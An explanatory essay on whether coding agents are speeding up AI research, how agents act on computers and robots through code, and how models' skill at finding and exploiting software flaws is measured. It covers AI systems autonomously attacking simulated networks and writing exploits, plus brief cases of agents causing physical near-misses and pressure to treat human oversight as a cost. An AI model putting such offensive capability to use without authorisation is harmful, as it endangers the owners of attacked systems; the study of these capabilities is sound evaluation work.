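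To estimate the actual figure, Cunningham and colleagues compare Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, which scores 16 points lower. They assume AI gave researchers no clear benefit at the start of this period and a fourfold benefit at the end, the median answer in Anthropic's March 2026 poll. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% a point, compounded.

They consider the fourfold figure very likely an overestimate. It also comes from staff rating Claude Mythos Preview, while the index gain comes from a different model. More importantly, labor is only part of research. One estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite puts researchers' salaries at about a third of the cost of training models. If labor has that weight in research effort, a fourfold increase in labor raises research effort only 1.6-fold, or 3% per index point.

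However, 9% per point is an average over the whole period. If productivity doubled over the first twelve points and again over the last four, the recent figure would be about 19% per point, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues believe the response is rising, because the move from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the move from GPT-1 to GPT-2. The 12-fold uplift in Anthropic's October polls would just reach the threshold if it came from the same 16 points. But the polls were informal and are weak evidence, and they concerned an internal model that probably scores higher than Opus 4.8.

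The return to research is just as uncertain. The estimate that efficiency triples each year comes from a 2024 study of pretraining. The paper also cites estimates of 2.5 times a year for pretraining at the largest scale and 10 times a year for the whole development process. The threshold rises to about 18% a point with the lower estimate and falls to about 7% with the higher one, which is low enough for the 9% that failed the test to pass.

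The 6.5 may be too high for a loop that runs on a fixed number of chips. There is evidence that algorithms have improved faster for large training runs than for small ones, so some improvements may help only while a company keeps adding computing power. But companies may have found such improvements because they were expanding, and Cunningham and colleagues suggest that researchers short of chips might look for improvements that work at small scale instead.

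A modest change in either of the first two terms can reverse the calibration's result, so the calibration is more useful for showing what to measure than for ruling out a self-sustaining acceleration.

### A calibration that needs two kinds of progress

In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) objects to models that treat research effort as a single quantity. In such a model, enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli instead separates capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, from efficiency, how much of that work each chip can do.

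AI progress accelerates only if agents' efficiency and capability both improve fast enough. If agents become cheaper to run but can't do new tasks, the tasks left to researchers limit the pace. If agents can do more tasks but don't become cheaper to run, the company has to spread the same chips over more work. Tadepalli calculates a return for each kind of progress, and both returns must exceed 1. His central estimates are 1.07 for efficiency and 3.45 for capability.

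The efficiency return is about 1.07, which is the yearly growth rate of efficiency (0.92) divided by that of research staff (0.86), both on a logarithmic scale. Its plausible range is 0.45 to 2.52. When Tadepalli drew all his inputs at random from their plausible ranges 200,000 times, both returns exceeded 1 in 49% of draws. He warns that this is not the probability of an acceleration, because the ranges only reflect how much published estimates disagree. An acceleration occurred in none of the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency growth, and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest.

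His capability estimate is less reliable than its distance from 1 suggests. It uses METR's time horizon and implies that each time the horizon doubles, AI automates about 60% of the research work that people still do. That percentage comes from the lengths of 96 tasks that METR selected for its AI test suite. The tasks that fill an AI researcher's year could have quite different lengths.

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, September 2026) considers what would happen after AI had taken over all of AI R&D. It cites returns to research of 1.2 to 1.9 from three areas of AI. If returns stayed at that level and nothing else held research back, progress would become ten times as fast within about a year and a half. Experiments are among the things most likely to hold research back.

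### Can more thinking replace experiments?

Chan and colleagues calculate that once AI matches expert researchers at today's running costs, one leading company's chips could run the equivalent of millions of them. But researchers also need chips to test their ideas. The researcher who removed duplicates had to train two models to test that one idea, and a million researchers with ideas of their own would have to wait for chips.

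The damage depends on how well careful thought can replace experiments, which economists measure by the elasticity of substitution, *σ*. If *σ* is above 1, enough extra labor can make up for any shortage of chips. If it is below 1, research effort hits a ceiling however many AI researchers there are. In the standard formula, if labor and chips start with equal weight, the ceiling is 2<sup>*σ*/(1−*σ*)</sup> times today's research effort:

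| Elasticity of substitution | Ceiling with unlimited AI researchers |
|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.3 times |
| 0.5 | 2 times |
| 0.67 | 4 times |
| 0.83 | 32 times |
| 1 or more | None |

Demirer and colleagues found an elasticity of 0.25 for successive stages of software projects. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, an article from the research organization Forethought, discusses an elasticity near 0.83, at which progress could become at most about 30 times as fast. A company moving at half that speed would make 15 years of today's progress in one year. A bottleneck may therefore keep progress from accelerating indefinitely but still allow a very large speedup.

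Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure *σ* from companies' behavior. Computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages between 2014 and 2024. If companies can easily replace people with computing, they should have responded by using much more computing per employee. The data consist of 27 observations, each covering one year at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic or DeepSeek.

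Whitfill and Wu estimated *σ* at 2.58 when they counted raw computing power, which would mean no ceiling on how much extra researchers could speed up progress. But the leading models also grew, so an experiment close to their size needed more computing every year. If computing becomes ten times cheaper while the models need a hundred times as much of it, such an experiment costs ten times as much. When they counted these large experiments instead of raw computing, the estimate was −0.10. Their economic model doesn't allow negative values, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

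The two results point to opposite conclusions, and we can't tell from the data which is right. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research computing, so they assumed it was always a third of training computing, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. With that assumption, the number of large experiments each company could run never changes in their data. The assumption also puts the same training figures on both sides of the second equation, so a close fit was almost guaranteed. The one-third figure is also doubtful, since Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 90% of OpenAI's R&D computing in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to final training runs.

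*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) gives computing about two-thirds of the weight in research, which reduces the return from extra researchers roughly threefold, to below 1. The same adjustment would lower Chan and colleagues' range from 1.2–1.9 to 0.4–0.6. It assumes that the weights stay fixed, but researchers may learn to get more from small experiments. They already use small models to predict some properties of large ones.

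Better evidence would come from giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labor and computing. Cunningham and colleagues admit that this would be expensive, so they propose asking managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing, or both. If doubling either one alone would help very little but doubling both would help a lot, labor and computing are poor substitutes for each other.

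### What OpenAI's hundredfold rise means

OpenAI has shifted some computing power from experiments or other research uses to coding agents. *GPT‑5.6* (2026), its July announcement of that model, reports that the share of research computing devoted to internal coding agents grew 100-fold in six months. Over the same period, the amount of text its agents processed inside the company grew about 22-fold. OpenAI warns that these figures measure adoption, not research progress.

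OpenAI didn't say what level the share reached, and that level matters more for the feedback loop than the 100-fold growth does. The share must have started at 1% or less, since it can't exceed 100%, but it could have risen from 0.05% to 5% or from 0.5% to 50%.

Cunningham and colleagues provide a way to use the level if a company publishes it. A company that spends its money well spends more on the inputs that contribute more, so the share of R&D spending that goes to running AI researchers indicates how much research depends on them. Cunningham and colleagues estimate from older studies that one extra index point is worth about as much as running 15–30% more copies of the AI. The response of research effort to capability is then 0.15 to 0.3 times the spending share. To reach the threshold of 0.15, a company would have to spend between about half and all of its R&D budget on running AI researchers.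 OpenAI's figure covers only computing, so a large share of it could be a much smaller share of the whole budget.

The rise in computing used by agents also makes the return to research harder to measure. Cunningham and colleagues left this computing out of their estimate of how fast research inputs had grown, because it was probably small when the efficiency data were collected. If a company now uses far more of it and algorithms improve no faster than before, the return to research has fallen.

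### Judgement, data and time

Research taste and checking the agents' work are also likely bottlenecks. Anthropic expects human review to become the bottleneck if its engineers can't read code as fast as Claude writes it.

Training data may also run short. Chan and colleagues cite a projection that the supply of internet text will grow too slowly after 2028 to support even the current rate of progress. Models can offset this by generating their own practice material in code and mathematics, but progress in biology may have to wait for laboratory results. Cunningham and colleagues mention an argument that most algorithmic progress has really been progress in data. Some of those gains, such as those from filtering web pages, can be made only once. It is easier to keep supplying better training environments, and agents can help build them.

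Some steps also take time no matter how many researchers work on them. A large training run can take three months or more. Companies can avoid some of this wait by improving an existing model after its main training, but nobody knows how much a model can improve this way.

These limits apply to a loop with fixed computing power, but companies keep buying chips. Better models bring in revenue, which pays for more chips and data to make the next models better. This economic loop can add to the acceleration, but it runs more slowly because companies have to wait for chip factories, data centers and electricity. It also depends on investors, who finance most of the spending.

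### Growth spurts and narrow progress

AI will probably help with some parts of model training much more than others. Cunningham and colleagues argue that this should cause growth spurts, in which progress accelerates for a while and then slows again.

Their simplest example is a kernel, a small program that carries out one operation on a chip, such as multiplying two tables of numbers. If a kernel already runs at half the speed the chip allows, even a perfect agent can only double its speed. The agent may do that in a week and look extraordinary, but it can't double the speed again.

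Even when one part of AI development can be improved without limit, further improvements to it can stop mattering. Suppose that training a model requires two processes, each costing $50 million, and agents can improve only one of them. Making that process ten times cheaper reduces the total from $100 million to $55 million. Another tenfold reduction saves only $4.5 million more, because almost all the remaining cost is in the other process. This is the same limit as in Brooks's argument about software, applied to the cost of training.

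Agents seem to improve unevenly. On OpenAI's internal tests, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 61% at writing kernels, about double GPT-5.5's 29%, but the score at debugging research systems rose only from 50% to 68%. OpenAI also says the model autonomously made several improvements to its own efficiency. Such gains are valuable, but they can reach a limit.

METR has seen the slowdown on a small scale. It had agents speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. The agents found improvements cheaply at first, but made little further progress after spending a few thousand dollars per run. People's progress slowed much less as spending rose, and each 1% gain in speed cost them an estimated $2,500 or so. The agents' curve comes from a single run, so progress might have lasted longer in another run.

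Even a lasting acceleration might be confined to narrow capabilities, which help improve AI algorithms, and not extend to broad capabilities, which are useful across the economy. Of the two, only narrow capabilities affect whether algorithms accelerate in the model, because the feedback loop depends on agents being able to improve training code. AI could therefore get better at optimization ever faster while improving only slowly at tasks such as advising the owner of an online shop.

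Cunningham and colleagues think a narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term, probably in software, mathematics and other work that a computer can check. This is a specific version of the engine and special-case readings combined, in which coding speeds up AI research but is a poor guide to other work. The acceleration might not stay narrow, though, because an agent that only tries to raise benchmark scores could discover a way for models to learn new work from a few examples, which would help in almost every occupation.

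### The pace of progress so far

If coding agents had already sped up AI progress a lot, the best scores on Epoch AI's index should be rising faster than before. The best score rose from 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, or about 16 points a year. That is only slightly faster than the trend since September 2024, which is 14 points a year.

The calibration implies about this much progress without extra help from AI. If algorithmic efficiency triples in a year and training compute grows 4.5-fold, its average rate since 2010, the index should rise by 6.5 × (ln 3 + ln 4.5), or about 17 points. But there is little public data on training compute since 2024. If it has grown more slowly than before, faster progress in algorithms may have made up the difference and kept the index rising steadily.

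Epoch did find an earlier acceleration, with the best score rising about 90% faster after April 2024 than before. Something other than coding agents must have caused most of that change, because Anthropic released Claude Code only in February 2025 and its staff did not report large productivity gains until later.

Evidence from inside Anthropic is more favorable to acceleration. METR estimated that the company's pace had nearly doubled, while Anthropic found that it had not sustained a twofold acceleration. These findings differ less than they seem to, because much of METR's plausible range is below two. A doubling at one company could also be hard to see in an index that tracks the best model from any company. As the 0.59 example shows, AI could roughly double the pace of progress while the loop remained too weak to sustain itself.

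In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (September 2026), Ramez Naam argues that there isn't one, and he reads OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat. OpenAI's later figures don't fit that reading well, since agents' success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks doubled between March and October. But agents could complete more tasks without speeding up the research, so Naam may still be right.

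Leaders of the AI companies describe the situation differently. In September, Dario Amodei of Anthropic wrote that recursive self-improvement "is starting to happen across the industry". This could be consistent with the calibration, because people use "recursive self-improvement" both for any AI that helps build better AI and for an acceleration that sustains itself. Chan and colleagues, who include Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, are more exact. They conclude that productivity gains have not reached the threshold for an intelligence explosion but are likely approaching it. They cite Cunningham and colleagues for this, so their paper doesn't independently support Cunningham and colleagues' estimate.

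Forecasts can also confuse automating AI research with speeding up AI progress. In May 2026, Jack Clark of Anthropic gave a 60% chance that an AI system would be able to build its own successor autonomously by the end of 2028. Cunningham and colleagues list this forecast as evidence for acceleration. But by their definitions, AI could take over all the research and progress could still slow down, if ideas became harder to find faster than the AI systems doing the research improved.

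A steady index also doesn't rule out that the loop has just passed the threshold. In Burtsev's model, the effect of an extra improvement can multiply by at most the reproduction number in each development cycle, which is the time a gain takes to lead to a better model. With a reproduction number of 1.1 and a six-month cycle, the effect would take more than three years to double.

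## Programs as a means of acting on computers and machines

A program can send an email, pay a bill or start a motor, so an AI system that can program can act on almost anything a computer controls. This is one way that progress in software engineering could turn out to preview progress in other work. If much office work consists of steps that a short program could carry out, a model that gets better at programming will also get better at office work, even without special training for it.

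### Reconciling accounts by hand and by script

The owner of the online shop wants to check that customers have paid for all 2,000 of October's orders. The shop's software lists the orders, and a payment company's website lists the payments. To check by hand, she opens each order, searches for its number on the payment company's site, compares the amounts and notes any difference. At 30 seconds an order, this takes almost 17 hours. An agent that does the same by looking at the screen and clicking might need four actions per order, or 8,000 in all. Even if it gets 99.9% of them right, it will make about eight mistakes.

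Many services also have an application programming interface, or API, which is a set of commands that other programs can send them. A coding agent can use the API to download both lists, then write a script:

```python
import csv

def load(path):
    with open(path) as f:
        return {row["order"]: row["amount"] for row in csv.DictReader(f)}

shop = load("orders.csv")
paid = load("payments.csv")

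for order in sorted(shop.keys() | paid.keys()):
    if shop.get(order) != paid.get(order):
        print(order, shop.get(order), paid.get(order))
```

The script prints every order where the two amounts differ. The first run prints all 2,000, because the shop writes £40 as 40.00 and the payment company writes it as 4000 pence. The agent sees that something is wrong, converts the pence to pounds and reruns the script, which then prints nine orders.

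To check this result, the agent compares the total of the payments in the original file with the total of those the script stored. The file's total is £36 higher. One customer had paid twice, but the script stores only one amount per order, so the second payment had overwritten the first.

Next month the owner can reuse the script with new files. If the payment company provided its list only as a PDF, the agent could write another program to extract the figures. But a script can repeat one mistake 2,000 times, as the first run did, and it can't determine what the owner should do about the nine orders. One customer may have paid £5 too little because the owner promised him a discount over the phone.

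### Scripts compared with fixed tool calls

Many agents act through tool calls instead of scripts. A developer gives the model a list of tools, such as one that looks up an order. The model writes a request that names a tool and its inputs in a rigid format called JSON. The program running the model carries out the request and adds the result to the text the model reads. With a script, the model can instead look up 2,000 orders in a loop and read only the nine that fail a check.

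*Executable Code Actions Elicit Better LLM Agents* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2024), an early comparison of action formats, tested 17 models on 82 tasks that typically required several tools, in areas such as finance and travel planning. With its method, CodeAct, the model writes Python for every action. CodeAct had the highest success rate, or tied for it, with 12 of the 17 models. The best model, a version of GPT-4, solved 74.4% of the tasks with code and 52.4% with JSON, and it needed about two fewer turns with code. Most of the open models solved almost none of the tasks in either format, and the advantage of code grew with the models' ability.

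Those models are obsolete, but in newer comparisons the benefit still depends on the model. *The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling* (Patel, Sen and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models from Anthropic and OpenAI on 309 tasks. Eleven of them did at least as well with code as with JSON, but the average over all 14 was slightly lower with code (77.0% against 78.6%). The lower average was due to three OpenAI models that typed the symbol for a line break instead of starting a new line, which crashed any script longer than one line. Without those three, the averages are about 82% with code and 78% with JSON.

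Code also helped with tasks that required many calls at once. Using JSON, Claude Sonnet 5 made every necessary call when a task required 70, but it failed every task that required 100. It completed the 100-call tasks when it used a script. GPT-5.6 Sol handled 100 calls in both formats.

However, the functions in this study only return their own inputs, so the study tests whether a model can write the right calls but not whether it can use real results. For example, when a task required the circumference of a circle as the input to a second function, the model had to calculate the circumference itself.

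*Beyond Plain MCP* (Rai, 2026) comes closer to office work. Rai, an independent researcher, built 12 mock services, including billing, a calendar and a customer database, with 42 tools in total. He published his plan before the main test and scored each of 119 tasks by inspecting the state of the services afterwards.

| Model | Success with tool calls | Success with scripts | Success with scripts, results not described | Tokens per task, tool calls | Tokens per task, scripts |
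|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 85.7% | 99.2% | 97.5% | 26,602 | 4,362 |
| Gemma-4-26B | 86.6% | 89.1% | 66.4% | 16,779 | 5,112 |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 36.1% | 55.5% | 16.0% | 74,608 | 7,553 |

Scripts cut the amount of text the models processed by 70–90%, because intermediate results no longer passed through the model. Gemma's small gain in success could be due to chance. When Rai removed his notes on what each tool returns, such as a list or a single record, two of the models did much worse with scripts than with ordinary tool calls (see the column on undescribed results). A model writing a script has to specify how to handle a result before seeing it, whereas a model that makes one call at a time can look at the result first. So an agent's success may depend on how well the software it uses is documented. Rai wrote the notes by hand, and the 119 tasks come from only 21 templates,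 so the sizes of these effects are uncertain.

Restricting a coding agent to scripts makes much less difference. In *When Does Restricting a Coding Agent to execute_code Help?*, Yang, Yu and Desell (2026) limited Claude Code and Codex to a single tool that runs code. Success rates changed by less than three percentage points. Costs fell by about 20% for Codex on software repairs and by 25% for Claude Code on self-contained computing tasks, but may have risen for Claude Code on repairs. The agents' usual tools already include a command line, so both could run programs either way. Writing code therefore seems to help most when the alternative is a fixed list of tools, as it is for many office assistants.

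### How coding agents moved into office work

Programmers were the first to use coding agents for other work. VentureBeat quotes Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, as saying that people used it to research vacations, build slide decks and clean up their email. Anthropic says that its own marketing and data teams also began using Claude Code instead of the chat interface. These anecdotes come from the company that sells the product, but they are plausible. *First impressions of Claude Cowork, Anthropic's general agent* (Willison, 2026) describes Claude Code as a general agent disguised as a developer tool, because it can do almost any computer task by running code if the user knows how to use it.

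Cowork gives other people access to the same abilities. The user chooses a folder and describes a result, and Claude plans the work and reads, edits or creates files. Anthropic's *Cowork* (2026) gives three examples: sorting and renaming downloads, turning screenshots into a spreadsheet of expenses, and drafting a report from scattered notes. A script can do nearly all of the sorting. For the expenses, the model has to read the screenshots, but a program can build the spreadsheet and check the total. Drafting the report depends mostly on the model's judgement and writing.

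Many workers and managers complain that AI tools produce work full of mistakes, which takes time to correct. According to Axios' *Anthropic's Claude advances on more office worker tasks* (2026), Anthropic responds that Cowork shares its architecture with Claude Code, which software engineers wouldn't trust if its output needed constant cleanup. This is weak reassurance, since engineers can trust Claude Code partly because they have tests for its output, while a manager has no such tests for a draft report.

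OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex* (2026) describes an agent that can do "nearly anything developers and professionals can do on a computer" and that uses code to operate it. For example, a researcher at OpenAI wanted to know how much work the new model did per turn. The model wrote several simple text-matching programs to recognize clarifying questions, satisfied users and progress on the task, ran them on all the session logs, and reported its conclusion. No such tool existed, and reading all the logs by hand would have been impractical.

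GPT-5.3-Codex was far better than GPT-5.2 at using a computer, but it only matched GPT-5.2 on OpenAI's test of well-specified office tasks from 44 occupations. Being better at using a computer therefore doesn't guarantee better finished work.

The usage data are too old and too coarse to show how much office work has followed. In its September 2025 Economic Index report, Anthropic found that coding and office and administrative tasks each made up a larger share of businesses' use of Claude through the API than of chatbot use. It classified 77% of the business use as automation, compared with about half of chatbot use. The report appeared before Cowork and doesn't isolate coding agents. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI seems to have published what share of its agents' work is unrelated to software.

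### Lambert's case for coding as the path to general agents

Nathan Lambert, the AI researcher who writes Interconnects, argued in September 2025 that coding agents will become general assistants. He expects users to give them all their digital work materials so the agents can help with research or editing at any hour. He had started doing this himself, giving agents all his articles (about 400,000 tokens) and asking for references relevant to a new essay. He called the project "very underbaked", but the agents found something useful.

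A coding agent has to break a large job into steps, decide how long to think about each one, and recover when a step fails. AI companies have improved these abilities through training and the software around the model, and Lambert also expects them to reuse this approach in other fields.

Lambert's argument relies on two claims. The first, that programs can reach most of the files and services office workers use, is well supported. The second is that an agent that plans a software repair well will also plan a market study well. His own examples support this less, because most were websites, scripts or searches, and he could judge the results himself. He also quotes a warning from Ross Taylor, whom he had interviewed, that people may confuse being more productive with avoiding mental effort. Taylor felt wonderful on some days with Claude Code but was fairly sure he had done less work.

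### Programming a robot dog and a drone

Before today's coding agents existed, researchers used language models to write programs that control robots, as in *Code as Policies*, a 2022 paper by Liang and colleagues. Wang and colleagues say that such early systems typically relied on basic movement commands that people had written in advance, and struggled to adjust when the robot's surroundings changed.

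In August 2025, Anthropic's *Project Fetch* tested how much Claude could help people with an unfamiliar machine. It randomly divided eight employees, none of them robotics experts, into two teams and asked each to make a four-legged robot fetch a beach ball. The team with Claude took about half as long on the tasks that both teams finished. Its largest advantage was in connecting a computer to the robot and its sensors, because Claude could quickly sort through several possible methods and some wrong instructions online. The other team believed some of that wrong information, gave up on the easiest method, and eventually needed a hint from the organizers.

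Claude's team wrote about nine times as much code as the other team, some of it for side projects. The team also told its robot to walk at one meter per second for five seconds when the other team's table was less than five meters away. An organizer caught the robot before it hit anyone. A programmer who makes a similar mistake in a container can delete the container and start again.

Neither team's robot could fetch the ball by itself. The experiment involved only two teams and one day of work, so it can't precisely measure how much Claude helped.

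Less than a year later, Claude Opus 4.7 tried the programming tasks alone. *Project Fetch* (Ilie, Freeman and Troy, 2026) reports that it took under 10 minutes on average to finish the four tasks that both human teams had completed, compared with 181 minutes for the team that had used Claude and 361 for the other. A researcher plugged in the laptop, typed the first instruction, approved commands and told the model when to start the next task.

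Claude still couldn't get the robot to fetch the ball. It could move the robot behind the ball but couldn't control the push. A person with a controller sees the ball drift, works out how the last movement caused this, and corrects the next one. A researcher with more robotics experience wrote a program that fetched the ball, so the robot was capable of it.

Anthropic hadn't made a concerted effort to improve Claude's robotics, and Ilie and colleagues attribute the progress to general scaling. This supports the preview reading, since Claude gained ability in a new field without special training. The special-case reading can also explain the results, because most of what improved was programming, such as reading a camera or sending commands, while the task that depended on fine physical control remained unsolved.

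*Project Pilot*, a drone experiment by Anthropic and Andon Labs, found a similar division. Models had to write software that lets a drone find a particular person in an office and follow them. Andon Labs, which tests AI agents, split this into five tasks, ran them in simulation, and compared the models' software with software its own staff had written using coding agents. In its best runs, Claude Fable 5 matched or beat the staff's software on every task except building a map of the office from video, but on average it did so on only three of the five.

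Fable 5 also built tools that it lacked. In one run, it made a simple simulation of the office to test its code before submitting it. In another, it used the lines between the floor tiles to estimate the tilt of the drone's camera to within four degrees. When Andon Labs tried the model's software on a real drone, the software followed a person more closely than the staff's version did, but it also flew the drone into a wall that it had mistaken for a doorway. The code ran normally with a bad map, so the model got no error message.

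### What programming doesn't solve

Some software has no API. If the shop's stock records are in an old program that only responds to mouse clicks, the agent still has to take thousands of separate actions. Models are getting better at clicking, but each action takes time and may go wrong. An agent might avoid the clicking by finding the file where the program stores its data, if the owner has permission to open it.

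Permissions matter even when an API exists. The agent only needs to read the payment records to match the accounts, but it needs permission to send money to refund the customer who paid twice. Anthropic warns that Cowork can delete files if it misunderstands an instruction. Users can limit it to certain folders, and Anthropic says Cowork asks before taking significant actions. Such restrictions reduce both the possible damage and what the agent can finish alone. Anthropic and Andon Labs expect that as agents become more reliable, companies will feel pressure to treat human oversight as a cost.

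Physical work is slow even when an agent writes code quickly. In a laboratory, a model could write instructions for a pipetting robot in seconds, but someone would still have to supply the chemicals and replace worn parts, and a cell culture might take days to grow. Andon Labs used simulations partly because they were much faster than repeated flights, but a simulated office doesn't include every wall that could mislead an agent in a real one.

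Robots are also expensive. *What work can robots do?*, Anthropic's index of American job tasks, finds that today's robots can technically do about 75% of physical tasks, though mostly under restricted conditions, but can compete on cost in only 0.3%. Rivière and Denain of Epoch AI report that companies use robots commercially for navigation, such as delivering food in several cities, but not for most industrial and household tasks. Better code may make robots more adaptable, but companies would still have to pay for motors and batteries.

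Programs also can't evaluate the results of a lot of office work. Suppose the shop's owner asks the agent to write to the customer who paid twice. A script can check that the letter has the right name and promises to refund exactly £36, but not whether the apology will keep him as a customer, so the owner has to read the letter before it goes out.

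## Coding skill as an early sign of cyber and other dangers

An agent that can program can also use computers without their owners' permission if it finds a flaw in their software. Finding such flaws takes much the same skill as fixing them, so progress in coding could give early warning of AI systems that can break into computers.

### Repairing a flaw and exploiting it

Suppose the online shop has a page where customers type an order number and see the name, address and goods. The program checks that the visitor has logged in, but not that the order is theirs. A programmer reviewing the page looks for unchecked assumptions and finds this one. She confirms the flaw by logging in as one test customer, requesting another's order and seeing the wrong person's address. Then she adds the missing check. An attacker would find and test the flaw the same way, but would copy the addresses instead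 of fixing it.

Other flaws are harder to use. Security researchers distinguish finding a weakness (vulnerability discovery) from working out how to take advantage of it (exploit development). Some weaknesses only make a program crash. To turn the crash into control of the machine, an attacker must understand in detail how the program uses memory, and usually fails many times first. Debugging takes the same kind of understanding and patience.

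A computer can check much of this work. A standard testing tool reports when a program touches memory that it shouldn't, which immediately shows whether a model has found a real memory error. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic sent the makers of the Firefox browser 112 bugs that Claude Opus 4.6 had found, and all of them turned out to be real. Evaluators can check a whole attack by hiding a secret on the target machine and seeing whether the model retrieves it.

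Cyber work therefore shares the conditions that made coding easy to train. We would expect cyber skill to rise along with coding skill whether coding is a special case or a preview of progress in other fields, so such a rise would not be evidence that coding predicts progress in fields without automatic checks.

### Whether Anthropic trained Mythos Preview to hack

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and at first gave it only to selected companies and open-source developers because of its skill at breaking into software. Carlini and colleagues, who tested the model for Anthropic, write that the company "did not explicitly train" it to do this. They attribute the skill to general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy, and say the same improvements made it better at patching flaws.

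The test setup was an ordinary coding agent. The researchers put a program and its source code in a container, started Claude Code, and gave it a one-paragraph prompt to find a security vulnerability. The model read the code, guessed where a flaw might be, and ran the program to check. In OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, it found a 27-year-old flaw. The thousand runs on OpenBSD cost under $20,000 and produced several dozen other findings. In FFmpeg, a widely used video program, the model found a 16-year-old flaw caused by a number that served both as a real label and as the marker for "no label yet". A careful reviewer could have spotted this flaw by reading the code, but nobody had, and tests with millions of random video files had also missed it.

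The improvement in exploit development was larger. Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released two months earlier, turned flaws in Firefox's JavaScript engine into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. When Carlini and colleagues repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, it succeeded 181 times.

A month before the announcement, Anthropic had written that Opus 4.6 was far better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them. Skill at repair therefore came first and was a valid warning, but it came only a month or two ahead. The exploit scores were close to zero and gave almost no warning.

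Anthropic's explanation of the cause is plausible but hard to check. The word "explicitly" doesn't rule out security bugs among the model's coding tasks, and public code contains many repaired security flaws that a model can learn from. OpenAI's experience doesn't settle the matter, because OpenAI says it did train GPT-5.3-Codex to identify vulnerabilities, according to SecurityBrief Asia. A company could test the claim by training two models the same way but giving only one of them security problems to practise on. No AI company seems to have published such a comparison.

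### What outsiders measured

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) provides good independent evidence of the size of the jump. It combines about fifteen cyber benchmarks, most of which test exploit development, into one index. On this index, Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead.

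If general coding gains were the cause, Mythos Preview should have been similarly far ahead in coding. But nobody could measure this well at the time, because METR's tasks were too short for the model and SWE-bench was close to saturated.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Mythos Preview on "The Last Ones", a simulated attack on a company network. The attack has 32 steps, from first exploring the network to taking it over, and would take a human expert an estimated 20 hours. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model finished the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. No model had finished it before, and Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps.

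AISI had told the model to attack, given it access to the network, and set no penalty for setting off security alerts. The network had no active defenders. AISI concludes that the model could attack at least small, weakly defended networks, but can't say whether it could attack well-defended ones. In this evaluation the model failed to complete a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", which involves industrial control systems. Epoch AI notes that AISI later reported that the stronger version Anthropic had released in April completed it in 3 of 10 attempts.

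In November 2025, AISI also estimated that the length of cyber tasks models can do was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026, its estimate was 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends, but AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* says it is unclear whether this is a new, faster trend. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports similar figures from a separate study by the research firm Lyptus, which tested ten security professionals for comparison. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* gives the conditions for AISI's estimates.

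| Estimate | Period | Doubling time | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, November 2025 | Not stated | 8 months | Same result at 50% and 80% reliability |
| AISI, February 2026 | Since late 2024 | 4.7 months | 80% reliability, at most 2.5 million tokens per attempt |
| Lyptus, 2026 | Since 2019 | 9.8 months | Based on METR's method |
| Lyptus, 2026 | Since 2024 | 5.7 months | Based on METR's method |

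In the network simulation, AISI allowed 100 million tokens, 40 times the limit used to measure the horizon, and Mythos Preview was still making progress when it had used them all. An attacker with a large budget could therefore get more from a model than the horizon suggests.

Lyptus found that Opus 4.6 succeeded about half the time on cyber tasks that take experts about three hours, while METR put the model's time horizon on mostly software tasks at about 12 hours. This gap of two doublings puts cyber skill roughly nine to eleven months behind coding skill at the recent rates. I wouldn't rely on this estimate, because the two studies used different budgets and human experts, and some of METR's tasks are cybersecurity tasks. But it suggests that coding skill would have given forecasters months of warning rather than years.

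### OpenAI's first High and Critical ratings

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets out which safeguards a model needs based on its dangerous abilities, with a High and a Critical level for each kind of danger. A model is rated High in cybersecurity if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating attacks from start to finish against reasonably well-defended targets.

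When OpenAI released GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025, it wrote that it expected models to cross this threshold soon, and it repeated the forecast for its next coding model, GPT-5.2-Codex. GPT-5.3-Codex, released on 5 February 2026, was the first launch it treated as High. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes the rating as a precaution, because OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model had reached the threshold but couldn't rule it out.

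All three were coding models, and Fortune (2026) interpreted the High rating as a judgement about coding and reasoning. But OpenAI's scores don't show that better coding raised GPT-5.3-Codex to High. It did about as well as GPT-5.2-Codex on a test of ordinary software engineering. It also matched its predecessor on professional hacking puzzles and was only slightly better at exploiting web applications (90% against 87%). The clear improvement was in long simulated attacks, where it solved 12 of 15 scenarios at least once in 16 tries, compared with 8 for GPT-5.2-Codex.

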